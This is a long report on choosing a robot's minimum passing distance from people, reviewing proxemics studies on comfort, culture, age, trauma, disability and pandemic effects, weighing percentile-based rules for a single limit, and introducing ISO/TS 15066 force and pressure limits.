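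People may use a rating scale differently, so one person's 5 may be another's 6, and someone has to decide which rating is good enough before a rating can become a limit. Participants also only had to attend to the robot, so their ratings may not apply to someone absorbed in a phone, who might not notice a pass from behind and might be startled by one in front. Distances between centres can mislead here too. Pepper is 48 cm wide and the participants' shoulders averaged about 42 cm, so a sideways pass at "50 cm" left a gap of about 5 cm.

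### Adding speed and timing

Pepper moved at 0.35 m/s, about a quarter of walking speed, past people who were standing still. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, had 32 people walk towards a wheeled robot in a hallway 3.2 m wide. The robot moved at 1.4 m/s, a normal walking pace, for half of them and at 2.8 m/s for the other half. Each person made five passes and rated comfort from 1 to 5. They believed the robot was autonomous, but an operator was steering it.

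Average comfort was 4.04 at the lower speed and 3.56 at the higher one. The best single predictor of comfort was the shortest projected time-to-collision, the time left before the person and robot would collide if both kept their current speed and direction. If they approach head-on at 1.4 m/s each, a gap of 2 m leaves about 0.7 seconds. With the robot at 2.8 m/s, the same 0.7 seconds requires nearly 3 m, so a limit based only on distance would leave people less time when the robot moves faster.

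None of the links with comfort was strong. On a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one, the link was 0.27 for time-to-collision, 0.22 for minimum distance and 0.21 for speed. The sideways gap at the moment of passing (the 90 cm in the corridor) had no statistically significant link with comfort.

Jafari and colleagues then built a predictor from six measures: speed, minimum distance, sideways gap, sharpness of the robot's turn, shortest time-to-collision, and the distance at that moment. Each measure earned up to two points, and a total of four or more meant "comfortable". They counted a person as actually comfortable after a rating of 4 or 5. Of the 82 passes that the predictor called comfortable, 64 were. Of the 63 that it called uncomfortable, 31 were comfortable after all. The odds of comfort were therefore 3.67 times as high when the predictor said so:

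(64 ÷ 18) ÷ (31 ÷ 32) ≈ 3.67

People were comfortable in 78% of the passes that the predictor classed as comfortable and in 49% of the rest. It classed 96 of the 145 passes correctly, only one more than a program that always answered "comfortable" would have. It did beat predictors that used only distance or only time-to-collision, and it identified 32 of the 50 uncomfortable passes, while the program that always answered "comfortable" would have missed all 50. But Jafari and colleagues tested it on the data they had used to build it, which usually makes a predictor look more accurate than it is, and the 145 passes came from only 32 people. The results are good evidence that a comfort limit should include speed and timing, but the predictor is not yet ready to install in a robot.

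### Reading eyes and bodies

People can't press a button or fill in a form every time a robot goes by, so a way to measure their comfort without asking would be useful. Kushina, Watanabe and colleagues tried eye-tracking in *SensHRPS* (2025). Nineteen people wore eye-tracking glasses during three-minute conversations with Ameca, a humanoid robot 1.87 m tall, at distances of 2 m, 1.5 m, 1 m and 0.5 m. They rated their comfort out of 10 after each conversation. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of thresholds, was then used to predict from the eye data whether each rating was at least 8.

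The program was right 67% of the time on people whose data had not been used to train it. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its "comfortable" predictions that were correct with the share of comfortable cases it identified, was 0.73 out of 1. The smallest pupil diameter during the conversation was the most useful predictor. A more elaborate type of model scored 0.87 in an earlier experiment with pairs of humans but only 0.57 with Ameca, so eye signals that indicate comfort with other people may not indicate comfort with robots.

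The conversations always went from far to near, so the one at 0.5 m was also always the fourth. Average comfort fell from 8.3 at 2 m to 7.7 at 1.5 m and then hardly changed. That drop might be due to distance, or to the novelty wearing off after the first three minutes. A random order would have separated these two effects.

Pupils also widen for reasons other than discomfort, such as dim light or mental effort. In the CALM experiment, Gao and colleagues recorded larger pupils in the narrow room, which matches what people said about it. In the wide room, however, pupils were slightly larger when the robot's arms were down than when they were straight out, although people found the lowered arms more comfortable. Their pupils may have been larger because they had let the robot come closer when its arms were down. Like skin conductance, pupil size can help a researcher decide when to ask a question,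 but it is too ambiguous to set a limit by itself.

### How weak the early evidence was

Published comfort distances vary widely. Neggers and colleagues report that about 40% of the people in Michael Walters's experiments were comfortable with a robot closer than 45 cm, while the older people tested by Elena Torta stopped a small humanoid at 160 to 180 cm. The robots, tasks and participants all differed, so both results may be right.

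Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020), in *How much distance do humans keep toward robots?*, tried to combine such results in a review and meta-analysis, which pools the statistics of many studies. It covered 27 studies with 1,299 participants. Half the studies had 37 participants or fewer, often too few to detect a small effect reliably. Many left out basic statistics, so Leichtmann and Nitsch had to get some figures by email or estimate them from graphs. Effects varied widely, and researchers seldom had a theory of why the factors they chose should matter. Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara (2022), in *Crisis Ahead?*, later used the review as one of their examples of why findings about people and robots may not hold up.

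Some had also tested many factors without adjusting for the number of tests. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm on each, five independent tests of factors that do nothing will produce at least one "finding" with a probability of

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

A researcher who compares people by height, sex, age, personality and pet ownership therefore has nearly a one in four chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist. Leichtmann and colleagues describe a team in another area of robotics that repeated its own 42-person experiment with samples of 140, 200 and 396 people, and most of the original results were not found again.

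Later work has fixed some of these problems. Leichtmann, Lottermoser and colleagues (2022), in *Personal space in human-robot interaction at work*, registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to search for a favorable result afterwards. They had a factory robot approach 72 people in a corridor of varying size, with and without a demanding mental task. Neither the space nor the task had a significant direct effect on comfort distance. Smaller spaces did leave people more aroused and less in control, and those feelings were associated with larger distances. The CALM experiment, by a different team with a different robot, also found no detectable effect of room size on stopping distance. Gao and colleagues also calculated beforehand how many people they needed and adjusted for multiple comparisons.

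Sample size remains a problem. Forty people who each experience every condition can be enough to show that outstretched arms matter on average, but they are too few to estimate with much confidence the distance that separates the most cautious fifth of the population from everyone else.

### Checks before using a number

Before using a published distance, a designer should check what the people in the experiment were doing. Participants sat in the CALM experiment and stood on footprints in the one by Neggers and colleagues. People walking in earlier hallway experiments were somewhat more comfortable at a given distance, perhaps because they could swerve. Tests for a hospital robot should include people in chairs, people on foot and people being overtaken, all at the speed the robot will use there.

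It should also run more than once. In the factory-robot experiment, comfort distances shrank as people gained experience, whereas Jafari and colleagues saw no such change over five passes. A second session after some weeks of living with the robot would show what the porter needs. The first session remains the better guide for visitors, who may never have a second. (Learning one person's limit over time is a separate task.)

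The participants' ages are easy to check, and they often make a study's results unsuitable for use elsewhere. The average age was 24.7 in the CALM experiment, 25.7 in the hallway with the fast robot and 25.8 in the conversations with Ameca, because universities recruit whoever is nearby. A hospital that relies on these studies is setting its robots' limits by people who are mostly younger and healthier than those in its corridors. It would do better to test twenty of its own patients and visitors, including some who use walking frames or wheelchairs.

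Finally, the designer should record what people say separately from what they do. A visitor may mark 90 cm on a drawing, rate the pass 5 out of 7 and still step back when the robot arrives. Averaging these into one comfort score would hide the disagreement. For a robot that passes strangers in a corridor, the step back deserves the most weight because it happened in the situation the limit is meant for. Not stepping back is weaker evidence of comfort, since a person standing against a wall has no room to do so.

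## Finding out how far people differ

A hospital can learn something about the people in its corridors by testing twenty patients and visitors, but a manufacturer that sells the same robot in Norway, Nigeria and Japan can't do that for every buyer. The manufacturer needs to know whether one distance suits people everywhere and, if not, whether a person's country, sex or age helps much in choosing a better one. Psychologists have studied these differences for decades, though mostly with people approaching other people.

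### The survey of 42 countries

Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues (2017), in *Preferred Interpersonal Distances*, questioned 8,943 people at 53 sites in 42 countries. They did the fieldwork in 2013, using advertisements, personal contacts and visits to shopping malls to look for ordinary residents instead of students. On a drawing with a scale from 0 to 220 cm, each person marked how close a stranger, an acquaintance and a close person could each come before a conversation stopped being comfortable.

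Sorokowska and colleagues give the averages as 135.1 cm for strangers, 91.7 cm for acquaintances and 31.9 cm for close persons. Designers should be wary of the first figure because it is probably not an average. The same three numbers appear in the paper's statistical model as intercepts, the distances the model predicts when everything else in it equals zero. Taken literally, 135.1 cm is the prediction for a newborn in a country with an average temperature of 0 °C and a score of zero on the Human Development Index, the United Nations' measure of income, schooling and life expectancy. The standard error of that intercept, a measure of its uncertainty, is 27 cm, far larger than it would be for an average of almost 9,000 answers.

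The rest of the model gives a more realistic figure. It subtracts 0.82 cm for each degree of average temperature and 34.13 cm for each full point on the development index, which runs from 0 to 1. For a country at 13 °C with a score of 0.8, and leaving out the smaller terms, the preferred distance from a stranger is

135.1 − (0.82 × 13) − (34.13 × 0.8) ≈ 97 cm

Other accounts of the same data also give averages of about a metre. In *Physical Spacing and Social Interaction Before the Global Pandemic*, Creighton, Capistrano and colleagues (2021), including two of the original researchers, reanalysed the answers from about 20 European countries. Most averaged less than 100 cm, even for strangers. CapRadio's *The COVID-19 Pandemic's Affect On Our Personal Space Boundary Norms* (2021) puts the American average at about 3 feet (91 cm) for strangers and a little over 2 feet for acquaintances. A robot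 that kept 135 cm from everyone because of the published "average" would therefore leave about 40 cm more than people in many countries asked for, and could never pass anyone in a corridor 2 m wide.

The encounters were imaginary because the study used a drawing, and Sorokowska and colleagues acknowledge that answering all three questions together may have made the answers depend on one another. The scale ended at 220 cm, so people who wanted more room than that couldn't say so. The questions were also about a conversation, which gives both people a reason to be close that they don't have when a robot is only passing through.

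### Sex, age and climate

Women wanted 3.67 cm more distance from strangers than men did and 2.65 cm more from acquaintances, but no more from people close to them. The true difference for strangers could plausibly be anywhere from about half a centimetre to 7 cm. Sorokowska and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because most earlier researchers had found that women stand closer. They suggest that norms may have changed since then, or that the earlier researchers had mixed up strangers with friends. The difference was especially large in Switzerland, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and Brazil, among other countries.

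They also left the sex of the approaching figure open. According to *Belonging matters*, adolescents usually stand closer to someone of the other sex than to someone of the same sex, and boys keep further from boys than girls do from girls. Two women may therefore have answered the same question quite differently if one pictured a male stranger and the other a female stranger.

Haim-Nachum, Sopp and colleagues (2024), in *Childhood maltreatment is linked to larger preferred interpersonal distances*, found no sex difference among 2,986 adults in various countries, who did a timed task with an approaching stranger and an approaching friend. Even if the 3.67 cm is real, it is smaller than the error of many robots' sensors and brakes, so it gives no reason to program one distance for women and another for men. (Whether the sexes differ in pain onset is a separate question, which matters for limits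 on force.)

Age made just as little difference. Each extra year added 0.08 cm to the distance from acquaintances and from close persons, so a 70-year-old would want about 3 cm more than a 30-year-old. For strangers, age had no detectable effect. Age can therefore hardly explain why the older people in Elena Torta's robot experiment stopped a small humanoid at 160 to 180 cm. The robot or the task probably mattered more. Nobody in the 42-country survey was younger than 17, and children seem to differ more. *Belonging matters* describes preferred distance as growing from childhood through adolescence into adulthood, so a limit measured on adults may be wider than most children need for comfort.

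For every 10 °C increase in a climate's warmth, people wanted strangers about 8 cm closer but people they were close to about 13 cm further away. Sorokowska and colleagues suggest that closeness may relieve some of the hardships of a cold climate. MinnPost's *How we define 'personal space' varies from person to person* (2017) interprets this as staying warm. The researchers also mention infection, which is more common in hot countries, as a possible reason to keep even a partner at a distance.

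None of this is as solid as a sample of 8,943 makes it sound. Temperature varies between places and not between neighbours, so the evidence on climate comes from 42 countries, however many people answered in each. The researchers also tested eight factors against three distances, 24 tests in all. A common correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests:

0.05 ÷ 24 ≈ 0.002

Only the link between temperature and the distance from close persons passes that threshold. The findings on sex, age and strangers in cold countries all had p-values between 0.01 and 0.04. The correction is a strict one, and earlier research gave some grounds for expecting a few of the results, so they may well be true. But they are too small and too uncertain to program into a robot. (Nor does the finding on temperature mean that people want more room in January. Sorokowska and colleagues compared places,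 not seasons.)

### How firm a country's rank is

Romania comes first in the survey for distance from strangers. The Romanian sample consisted of 56 people, 48 of them women. The shortage of men is less of a problem than it looks. Women made up 86% of the Romanians and 55% of the whole survey, so at 3.67 cm per woman the imbalance accounts for only

(0.86 − 0.55) × 3.67 ≈ 1.1 cm

The small number of people matters more. Suppose individual answers within a country have a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 40 cm. The standard error of the average is then 40/√56, or 5.3 cm, for Romania, which had 56 participants, and 40/√603, or 1.6 cm, for Nigeria, which had 603. The Romanian average could be 10 cm too high or too low. It is more likely to be too high than too low, because a country is more likely to rank first out of 42 if chance has raised its average.

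The samples also differed in age and sex. The Serbian participants averaged 25 years old, and more than four in five were women. The Swiss participants averaged 49, and three in five were men. The model can adjust for age and sex, but not for whom the local researchers knew or which shopping mall they visited. It is safe to conclude that national averages differ, and that countries near opposite ends of the ranking probably differ in the direction shown, but the exact order means very little.

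### Contact and noncontact cultures

Edward Hall classified cultures as well as distances. He said that people in contact cultures stand close and touch often, and he placed southern Europe, Latin America and the Arab world in this group. He classed North America, northern Europe and Asia as noncontact cultures. This division is attractive to a robot manufacturer, who would need only two settings, chosen by region. Early researchers often supported it, but many of them tested it on foreign students in the United States, who are an unrepresentative sample of their home countries.

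The European data partly fit Hall's scheme. Creighton and colleagues list Norway, Britain, Germany and Switzerland among the countries where people wanted about a metre or more from strangers, and Greece among those where people stood closer. But Poland and Russia are in the same group as Greece, and Portugal, which Hall's scheme would class as a contact culture, is in the same group as Norway. On these figures the Portuguese want slightly more distance from strangers than Americans do. Hungary and Estonia, the only two countries in the comparison where people wanted more than a metre even from acquaintances, have no obvious place in the scheme.

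The results on temperature fit Hall's categories even less well. His contact cultures are mostly in warm countries, and people in warm countries did let strangers come closer. But they also wanted more distance from people they were close to, which is hard to reconcile with a general preference for closeness. Across the survey, the distance people wanted from strangers was only loosely related to the distance they wanted from people they were close to (a correlation of 0.38, where 1 is a perfect match), so one label per country cannot describe both.

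*Cultural and relational factors in interpersonal distance regulation* (Iandolo, López de la Nieta and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse of Hall's prediction. In the study, 305 university students in Madrid, Trento and Nagasaki watched six figures, one of them a robot, walk towards them on a laptop screen at two speeds, and pressed the space bar when a figure seemed too close. The remaining distance, in the program's own units, averaged 8.42 for the Spanish students, 7.72 for the Italians and 7.34 for the supposedly noncontact Japanese, who let the figures come closest. Men and women did not differ detectably within any of the three countries, so the uneven share of men, 70% of the Japanese group and 31% of the Italian group, probably doesn't explain the result.

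The screen might explain this result. Iandolo and colleagues think that norms about closeness may not carry over from real encounters to a flat image, which has no smell, warmth or breath. The Japanese students also scored higher on a questionnaire about avoiding emotional intimacy, and people who avoid intimacy may tolerate a figure they don't have to respond to. But an earlier study, summarised by Haim-Nachum and colleagues, also used a virtual task and found the opposite for roughly the same comparison, with East Asians preferring larger distances than Europeans.

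The results for robots are no clearer. *Cultural Differences in how an Engagement-Seeking Robot should Approach a Group* (2014) reports an online survey of 181 people in China, the United States and Argentina, who judged how appropriate it was for a robot to approach a group in various ways. Participants wanted the robot to stay out of the intimate zone, as they would expect of a human. Contrary to Hall's map, the Chinese accepted closer approaches than the Americans did, and the Argentinians answered much like the Americans.

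*Investigating the Influence of Culture on Proxemic Behaviors for Humanoid Robots* (Eresha, Häring and colleagues, 2013) reports that Arab participants stood closer to robots than German participants did. The experiment used two real Nao robots, humanoids 56 cm tall. Twelve Arab and twelve German participants placed one robot near the other as if for a three-way conversation, then chose where to stand themselves. The Arabs stood 65.8 cm from the robots on average and the Germans 85.6 cm. Both groups left about 60 cm between the two robots, so they differed in where they stood themselves, not in how far apart they thought people in a conversation should generally be. The robots stood still and silent throughout, so the results may not apply to robots that approach people.

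Hall's division therefore predicts some comparisons correctly and gets others backwards, and its accuracy seems to depend on whether people meet a figure on paper, on a screen or in a room. Judging by the only survey that compared Argentina and China for robots, a manufacturer who narrowed the robot's distance for Argentina and widened it for China would make the distance less comfortable for people in both countries.

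### National averages and individual people

People from the same country differ a great deal, so a robot that meets one person at a time could not rely on national averages alone, even if Hall had been right and the averages were known to the centimetre.

A simple way to see how much is to pick one person at random from each of two countries and ask how often the person from the "distant" country wants less space than the person from the "close" one. If the answers in each country roughly follow a bell curve, with averages m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the share of such reversed pairs is

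Φ( −(m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) )

where m₁ is the larger average and Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If the two averages are equal, the share is 50%. It falls towards zero as the averages move apart compared with the spread.

In the Nao experiment, the standard deviations were 26.3 cm for the Germans and 19.7 cm for the Arabs, which combine to 32.9 cm. The averages differed by 19.8 cm, or 0.60 combined standard deviations. If both groups follow bell curves, 27% of German-Arab pairs would go against the averages. The comparison of students in Madrid and Nagasaki needs no such assumption, because Iandolo and colleagues report a statistic that counts the pairs directly. The Spanish student wanted more room in 8,865 of the 12,000 possible pairs (100 × 120), and the other 26% went the other way.

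| Comparison | Average distances | Pairs that go the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Spain and Japan (Iandolo and colleagues) | 8.42 and 7.34 units | 26% |
| Spain and Italy (same experiment) | 8.42 and 7.72 units | 36% |
| Italy and Japan (same experiment) | 7.72 and 7.34 units | 39% |
| Germans and Arabs (Eresha and colleagues) | 85.6 and 65.8 cm | 27% |

All four differences between averages were statistically significant. But a robot that gave every Spaniard more room than every Japanese person would still give the extra room to the wrong person in a quarter of Spanish-Japanese pairs.

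Haim-Nachum and colleagues supply figures for a larger set of countries. In the units of their task, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) was 0.34 between countries and 0.98 within them. The country's share was

0.34 ÷ (0.34 + 0.98) ≈ 26%

The other 74% was variation among people living in the same country. These figures imply that if two countries are chosen at random and one person is picked from each, the two people will differ in the opposite direction from their countries' averages about one time in three. Even if one country's average is a full standard deviation above the international average and the other's is a full standard deviation below it, this still happens about one time in five. The 26% is a rough figure because the countries contributed very unequal numbers of people, some only one. It also applies to this task, not to the paper scale in the 42-country survey.

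Most of the variation within countries seems to come from stable differences between people rather than from noise, such as pressing a key too soon or misjudging a drawing. Haim-Nachum and colleagues found that these stable differences were about five times as large as the leftover variation in each person's own responses (0.99 against 0.20). In laboratories, too, a person's preferred distance changes little from one measurement to the next as long as the situation stays the same.

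Knowing someone's country is therefore some help, but less than 26% suggests. Take a group of hospital visitors from many countries whose comfort distances have a standard deviation of 30 cm. If the robot used one average for all of them, its typical error would be 30 cm. If it knew each visitor's country and the correct average for it, the error would be

30 × √(1 − 0.26) ≈ 26 cm

That is an improvement of 4 cm, and it assumes that the robot can tell where people come from, which it usually can't do without guessing from their appearance. (Robots that use cultural profiles are a form of personalization, with problems of their own.)

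Statisticians call it the ecological fallacy to draw conclusions about individuals from figures about groups. A comfort limit concerns the person in front of the robot, so setting it from a country's average would be an example of this fallacy. The averages are still useful for questions about whole countries. In *National Preferred Interpersonal Distance Curbs the Spread of COVID-19*, Gokmen, Turen and colleagues (2020) used image software to read the averages for 40 countries off the survey's published graph. They found that the disease had spread more slowly in the first weeks in countries where people preferred more distance. Other differences between the countries may explain that result, but the question and the data were both about countries.

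### When the robots came closer

Eresha and colleagues then tested whether people would prefer the distance typical of their own culture. Two Nao robots chatted in gibberish, noticed the participant, walked over and stopped at either 65 cm, the typical Arab distance, or 85 cm, the typical German one. Everyone saw both versions. Each group split evenly between the two distances, so culture had no effect on the overall choice.

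About half of the participants had not noticed that the distances differed. Among those who did, five of six Arabs preferred the Arab distance, four of seven Germans preferred the German one, and another German liked neither. So nine of the twelve who chose a distance picked their own culture's. This is weak evidence of a cultural difference, because random choices would produce nine or more such matches about 7% of the time, and Eresha and colleagues looked at this subgroup only after finding nothing in the whole group.

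A questionnaire on attitudes to robots, which people filled in before the robots moved, predicted their choice better than their culture did. People who preferred 65 cm averaged 2.75 for anxiety, and those who preferred 85 cm averaged 3.68. Arabs and Germans had almost identical scores (3.19 and 3.25). The study included so few people that this result may not hold elsewhere. If it does, a robot's owner would learn more by asking visitors how they feel about robots than by asking where they are from.

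Accepting a robot is also different from wanting it close. In a survey by Zeng and colleagues, 176 Germans and 169 Japanese people saw a picture of a cleaning robot about a metre tall and rated how far they would accept such robots in their city. On a scale from 1 to 7, the Germans averaged 5.74 (standard deviation 1.52) and the Japanese 5.44 (1.25), a difference that was only just statistically significant. If the scores follow bell curves, the Japanese person would be the more accepting in about 44% of German-Japanese pairs. The Japanese respondents saw the robot as more of a physical threat (3.27 against 2.52), but the two groups barely differed in how much discomfort they associated with it.

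Zeng and colleagues asked about a picture and never mentioned distance. A city council can use their results to judge whether residents are likely to welcome a cleaning robot, but its engineers can't use them to set d_min. The survey also doesn't show that robots should keep further away from people in Japan, and the students in Nagasaki in fact let approaching figures come closer than the Europeans did.

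### Trauma, anxiety and disability

Childhood abuse or neglect can give people reason to dislike anyone coming close. Haim-Nachum and colleagues asked their participants about both, and about two-thirds had experienced some form of maltreatment. People with higher maltreatment scores preferred larger distances, from friends as much as from strangers, and the pattern was similar across countries. The effect was small. People who scored one standard deviation higher preferred distances that were 0.08 of a standard deviation larger on average. If people with fairly high scores were paired with people with fairly low ones, the higher scorer would want more room in roughly 55 pairs out of 100, compared with 50 by chance.

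The kind of maltreatment seemed to matter, but studies differ on how. In this large sample, physical neglect and physical abuse were most strongly linked to distance, while emotional abuse had no significant link. Haim-Nachum and colleagues also describe two smaller studies from Switzerland. Lüönd's team found that, among people without symptoms of depression, only emotional abuse was linked to larger distances. Hautle's team found a link for every kind of maltreatment, with or without depression. The larger sample deserves more weight on whether there is an effect at all, but it is still unclear which experiences produce it.

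Symptoms of post-traumatic stress had no detectable link with preferred distance once the researchers had controlled for maltreatment, social anxiety and the other measures. Surprisingly, people with more social anxiety preferred shorter distances, whereas in the Nao experiment people who were more anxious about robots preferred longer ones. Anxiety covers different fears, and someone who fears being judged by other people may be comfortable with a robot, so a diagnosis of "anxiety" in a care home's records is not a good basis for a robot's settings.

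The small average effect is of limited use to a hospital. It would be inappropriate for staff to ask visitors about their childhood, and the answers would barely improve the limit. But even when the average effect is small, a few people may find a close approach distressing, and they can say so without giving a reason.

The large surveys are least useful on disability. Sorokowska and colleagues asked participants for only their age and sex, so nobody can calculate a figure for autistic people or wheelchair users from the 8,943 answers. Iandolo and colleagues excluded everyone who reported a psychological or psychiatric diagnosis, as researchers often do to keep a comparison clean. The people with the most to lose from a badly chosen limit are therefore either left out of the data or impossible to identify in it.

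Even better data might not produce one figure for each group. Suppose half of the autistic people in a building want 40 cm more room than the average visitor and half want 40 cm less. The average difference is zero, so a researcher who compared only averages would report that autism makes no difference, though the ordinary limit would suit none of the autistic people. Researchers studying such a group should publish the whole spread of answers.

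People who use mobility aids can be expected to want a robot to stay farther away, both because the equipment takes up space in front of the body and because stepping aside is harder for them. A robot 90 cm from a person's chest may be much closer to their walking frame or wheelchair footrests. How much more distance they want has to be measured on the robot in question.

The measurement need not be a large project. If wheelchair users' comfort distances have a standard deviation of 30 cm, the number of people needed to know their average to within 10 cm, with 95% confidence, is

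(1.96 × 30 ÷ 10)² ≈ 35

A rehabilitation hospital could find 35 volunteers in a few weeks, though they would still be too few to locate the most cautious fifth.

### Preferences that move

The pandemic also changed the distances people prefer. *COVID-19 and Social Distancing* (Croy, Heller and colleagues, 2024) combined two international surveys with nearly 14,000 responses in total. One was from two years before the pandemic, and the other was from May and June 2021, when infection rates were fairly low. Preferred distances grew by 54% between the two surveys. They grew in every country and for every type of relationship, and most among people who considered themselves vulnerable to disease.

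A 54% increase would take a preferred distance of 1 m to 1.54 m. That change is more than ten times the sex difference in the 42-country survey, and it happened within about three years. National preferences for distance can't be as deeply rooted as Hall's map makes them look.

How people behaved is less clear. Participants in Croy's surveys reported more touching during the pandemic than before it, which surprised the researchers. *Perception of interpersonal distance and social distancing before and during COVID-19 pandemic* (Givon-Benjio, Sokolover and colleagues, 2024) measured distance before the pandemic, early in it and late in it. Participants kept the same distance from others after the outbreak as before, but they now judged other people to be further away than they really were. Only those who were very afraid of the virus saw others as closer and wanted more room. The 54% may therefore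 partly reflect what people had learned to regard as the correct answer.

Later measurements suggest that the increase faded slowly and unevenly. Welsch, Wessels and colleagues (2021), in *Physical distancing and the perception of interpersonal distance in the COVID-19 crisis*, interviewed 136 Germans in March and April 2020, who preferred larger distances than before the outbreak. *Interpersonal distance perception during the normalization of an pandemic situation*, a Chinese study, puts the German increase at 1.5 to 2 times the earlier distance and adds that some of it remained after two waves of infection. Participants in the Chinese study faced virtual figures as life was returning to normal. They kept the pre-pandemic distance only from figures that wore a mask and had received a booster vaccine, and stayed further away from the others.

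Robots don't cough, so there is little reason for the part of the increase that came from fear of infection to apply to them. But people might still keep the extra distance out of habit, and in a hospital they may well wonder whether a robot has carried germs from the last ward. None of these researchers tested robots. Until someone does, an engineer who uses a published distance should note the year it was measured as well as the country, and treat a figure from 2013 or 2021 as a starting point for a new test.

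## Turning many comfort levels into one limit

Suppose the hospital has measured the comfort distances of several hundred patients, visitors and staff, using its own robot at working speed. The controller still accepts only one value of d_min, so someone has to choose a rule for deriving it from those distances. The usual rules can give values a metre apart, even when everyone agrees on the measurements.

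### Four rules

The easiest rule is to set the limit at the average of people's comfort distances. The average minimizes the sum of squared differences between the limit and each person's comfort distance, so using it means treating 10 cm too much room as exactly as bad as 10 cm too little. That is an odd choice for a robot that passes people, because 10 cm too little makes someone step back, while an extra 10 cm often makes no difference to the owner. The average also leaves roughly half of the people uncomfortable.

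A percentile rule places the limit at a chosen point in the spread. At the 95th percentile, 95 people in 100 have enough room. The discomfort rate, the share of people for whom the limit is not protective enough, is then 5%. The value judgment lies in the choice of percentile, and a little arithmetic makes it explicit. If each centimetre of missing room does harm c₁ and each centimetre of unneeded room costs c₂, the total is smallest at the percentile

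p = c₁ ÷ (c₁ + c₂)

When a missing centimetre is as bad as an unneeded one, p is 50%. Choosing the 95th percentile means treating a missing centimetre as 19 times as bad as an unneeded one. A committee that can't agree on a percentile may find it easier to discuss this ratio.

A percentile taken over everyone gives each person equal weight, which is its main attraction. But like an average, it can hide a group's discomfort, for example if most of the 5% left out use wheelchairs.

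A manufacturer can keep every group's discomfort rate at or below 5% by setting a limit for each group at that group's 95th percentile. This approach reflects the judgment that people in a small group deserve the same protection as people in a large one. Someone must decide which groups to check, and each group needs a sample large enough to estimate its 95th percentile. Unless the robot can tell the groups apart (a form of personalization), it has to apply the largest group limit to everybody.

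The remaining rule sets the limit by the most sensitive person, on the principle that no saving of time justifies making anyone uncomfortable. That principle is much harder to defend for discomfort than for a broken bone, where few people would object to it, and Feinberg would have given an unusual sensitivity little weight. The rule also has a practical defect. The limit tends to become stricter as more people are tested, because the most sensitive person in a sample of 1,000 is usually more sensitive than the most sensitive in a sample of 100.

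### The rules in a corridor

All the measurements in this example are invented. Group A makes up 80% of the people in a building, and their comfort distances average 0.80 m, with a standard deviation of 0.25 m. Group B makes up the other 20%, with an average of 1.20 m and a standard deviation of 0.30 m. Group B might be people with walking frames or wheelchairs. If both groups follow bell curves, the discomfort rate in a group with average m and standard deviation s, at a limit d, is

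1 − Φ((d − m) ÷ s)

where Φ again gives the proportion of a standard bell curve below a value. The overall average is 0.88 m. For group A this gives 1 − Φ(0.32), or 37%, and for group B it gives 1 − Φ(−1.07), or 86%.

| Rule | Limit | Uncomfortable in A | Uncomfortable in B | Uncomfortable overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of everyone | 0.88 m | 37% | 86% | 47% |
| 95th percentile of everyone | 1.43 m | under 1% | 22% | 5% |
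| 95th percentile within each group | 1.69 m | under 0.1% | 5% | 1% |
| Most sensitive person in about 1,000 | 1.97 m | almost none | 0.5% | 0.1% |

At 1.43 m, the owner can truthfully say that 95% of people are comfortable. In a crowd of 1,000, however, about 49 are uncomfortable, and 44 of them belong to group B, which makes up only a fifth of the population. To reduce the uncomfortable share of group B to 5%, the robot would have to stay another 26 cm away from everyone, including the 951 people who were already comfortable.

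The percentile of everyone also depends on who turns up to be measured. Suppose people in group B find it harder to get to the laboratory and make up only 5% of the volunteers. The 95th percentile of the sample is then about 1.27 m. In the building, that limit leaves 41% of group B uncomfortable and 11% of people overall, more than twice what the owner intended. This can happen without anyone being prejudiced against group B. Requiring the same percentile within each group is safer here because it does not depend on how many people from each group took part, provided there were enough to measure.

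A robot meets a person in a corridor 2.4 m wide, a little wider than the one in the earlier examples. The robot takes up 0.6 m and the person, standing against the wall, takes up 0.5 m, so the gap between them can be at most 1.3 m. With a limit of 0.88 m, the robot can pass. With a hard constraint of 1.43 m or 1.69 m, it has to stop and wait for the person to leave.

With either of those limits as a soft constraint, the robot moves to the far wall and passes at 1.3 m, which is too close for 2% of group A and 37% of group B, compared with 86% of group B under the average. The robot passes at the same distance whether the specified limit is 1.43 m or 1.69 m, so a buyer who sees a generous limit in a brochure also needs to know what the robot does when it doesn't have enough room to keep to it. The owner may reasonably prefer the soft constraint, because a stopped robot also causes problems,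 some of them for people in group B who are waiting for a delivery.

### A real case: how hard a robot may press

Standards bodies have already turned widely varying human thresholds into single limits for robots, though for force and pressure rather than distance. In 2016, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 for industrial robots that work beside people. It covers several methods, including power and force limiting, in which an unfenced robot keeps any contact gentle enough to be acceptable. ISO warned in the introduction that it expected the force and power values to change in later editions.

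The specification distinguishes two kinds of contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot clamps a part of the body against something, such as a hand against a table. In transient contact, it bumps into someone who can recoil. For either kind there is a limit on force, which matters most for broad or padded surfaces, and a limit on pressure, which matters most for edges and corners. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, a report from the Fraunhofer IFF research institute in Magdeburg, describe how the two fit together. For a contact area A, a pressure limit P and a force limit F_max, the permitted force is

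F(A) = P × A for small areas, and F_max for larger ones

With a pressure limit of 270 N/cm² and a force limit of 160 N, a robot reaches the pressure limit first when the contact area is below about 0.6 cm² and the force limit first when the area is larger, assuming even pressure. (A newton, N, is roughly the weight of a small apple.) The robot has to meet both limits, according to DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from the umbrella body of Germany's workplace accident insurers.

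### What the Mainz study measured

ISO's limits on clamping pressure come from a University of Mainz study that measured pain onset for the German insurers. DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* summarizes the study, which finished in 2014. It tested 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, including 57 men and 40 metalworkers, at 29 sites on the body. A machine pressed a square plunger with 14 mm sides and rounded edges against each site. According to DGUV's *Pain threshold map*, the force rose by 2 to 5 N a second until the person pressed a button to signal that the pressure had become painful.

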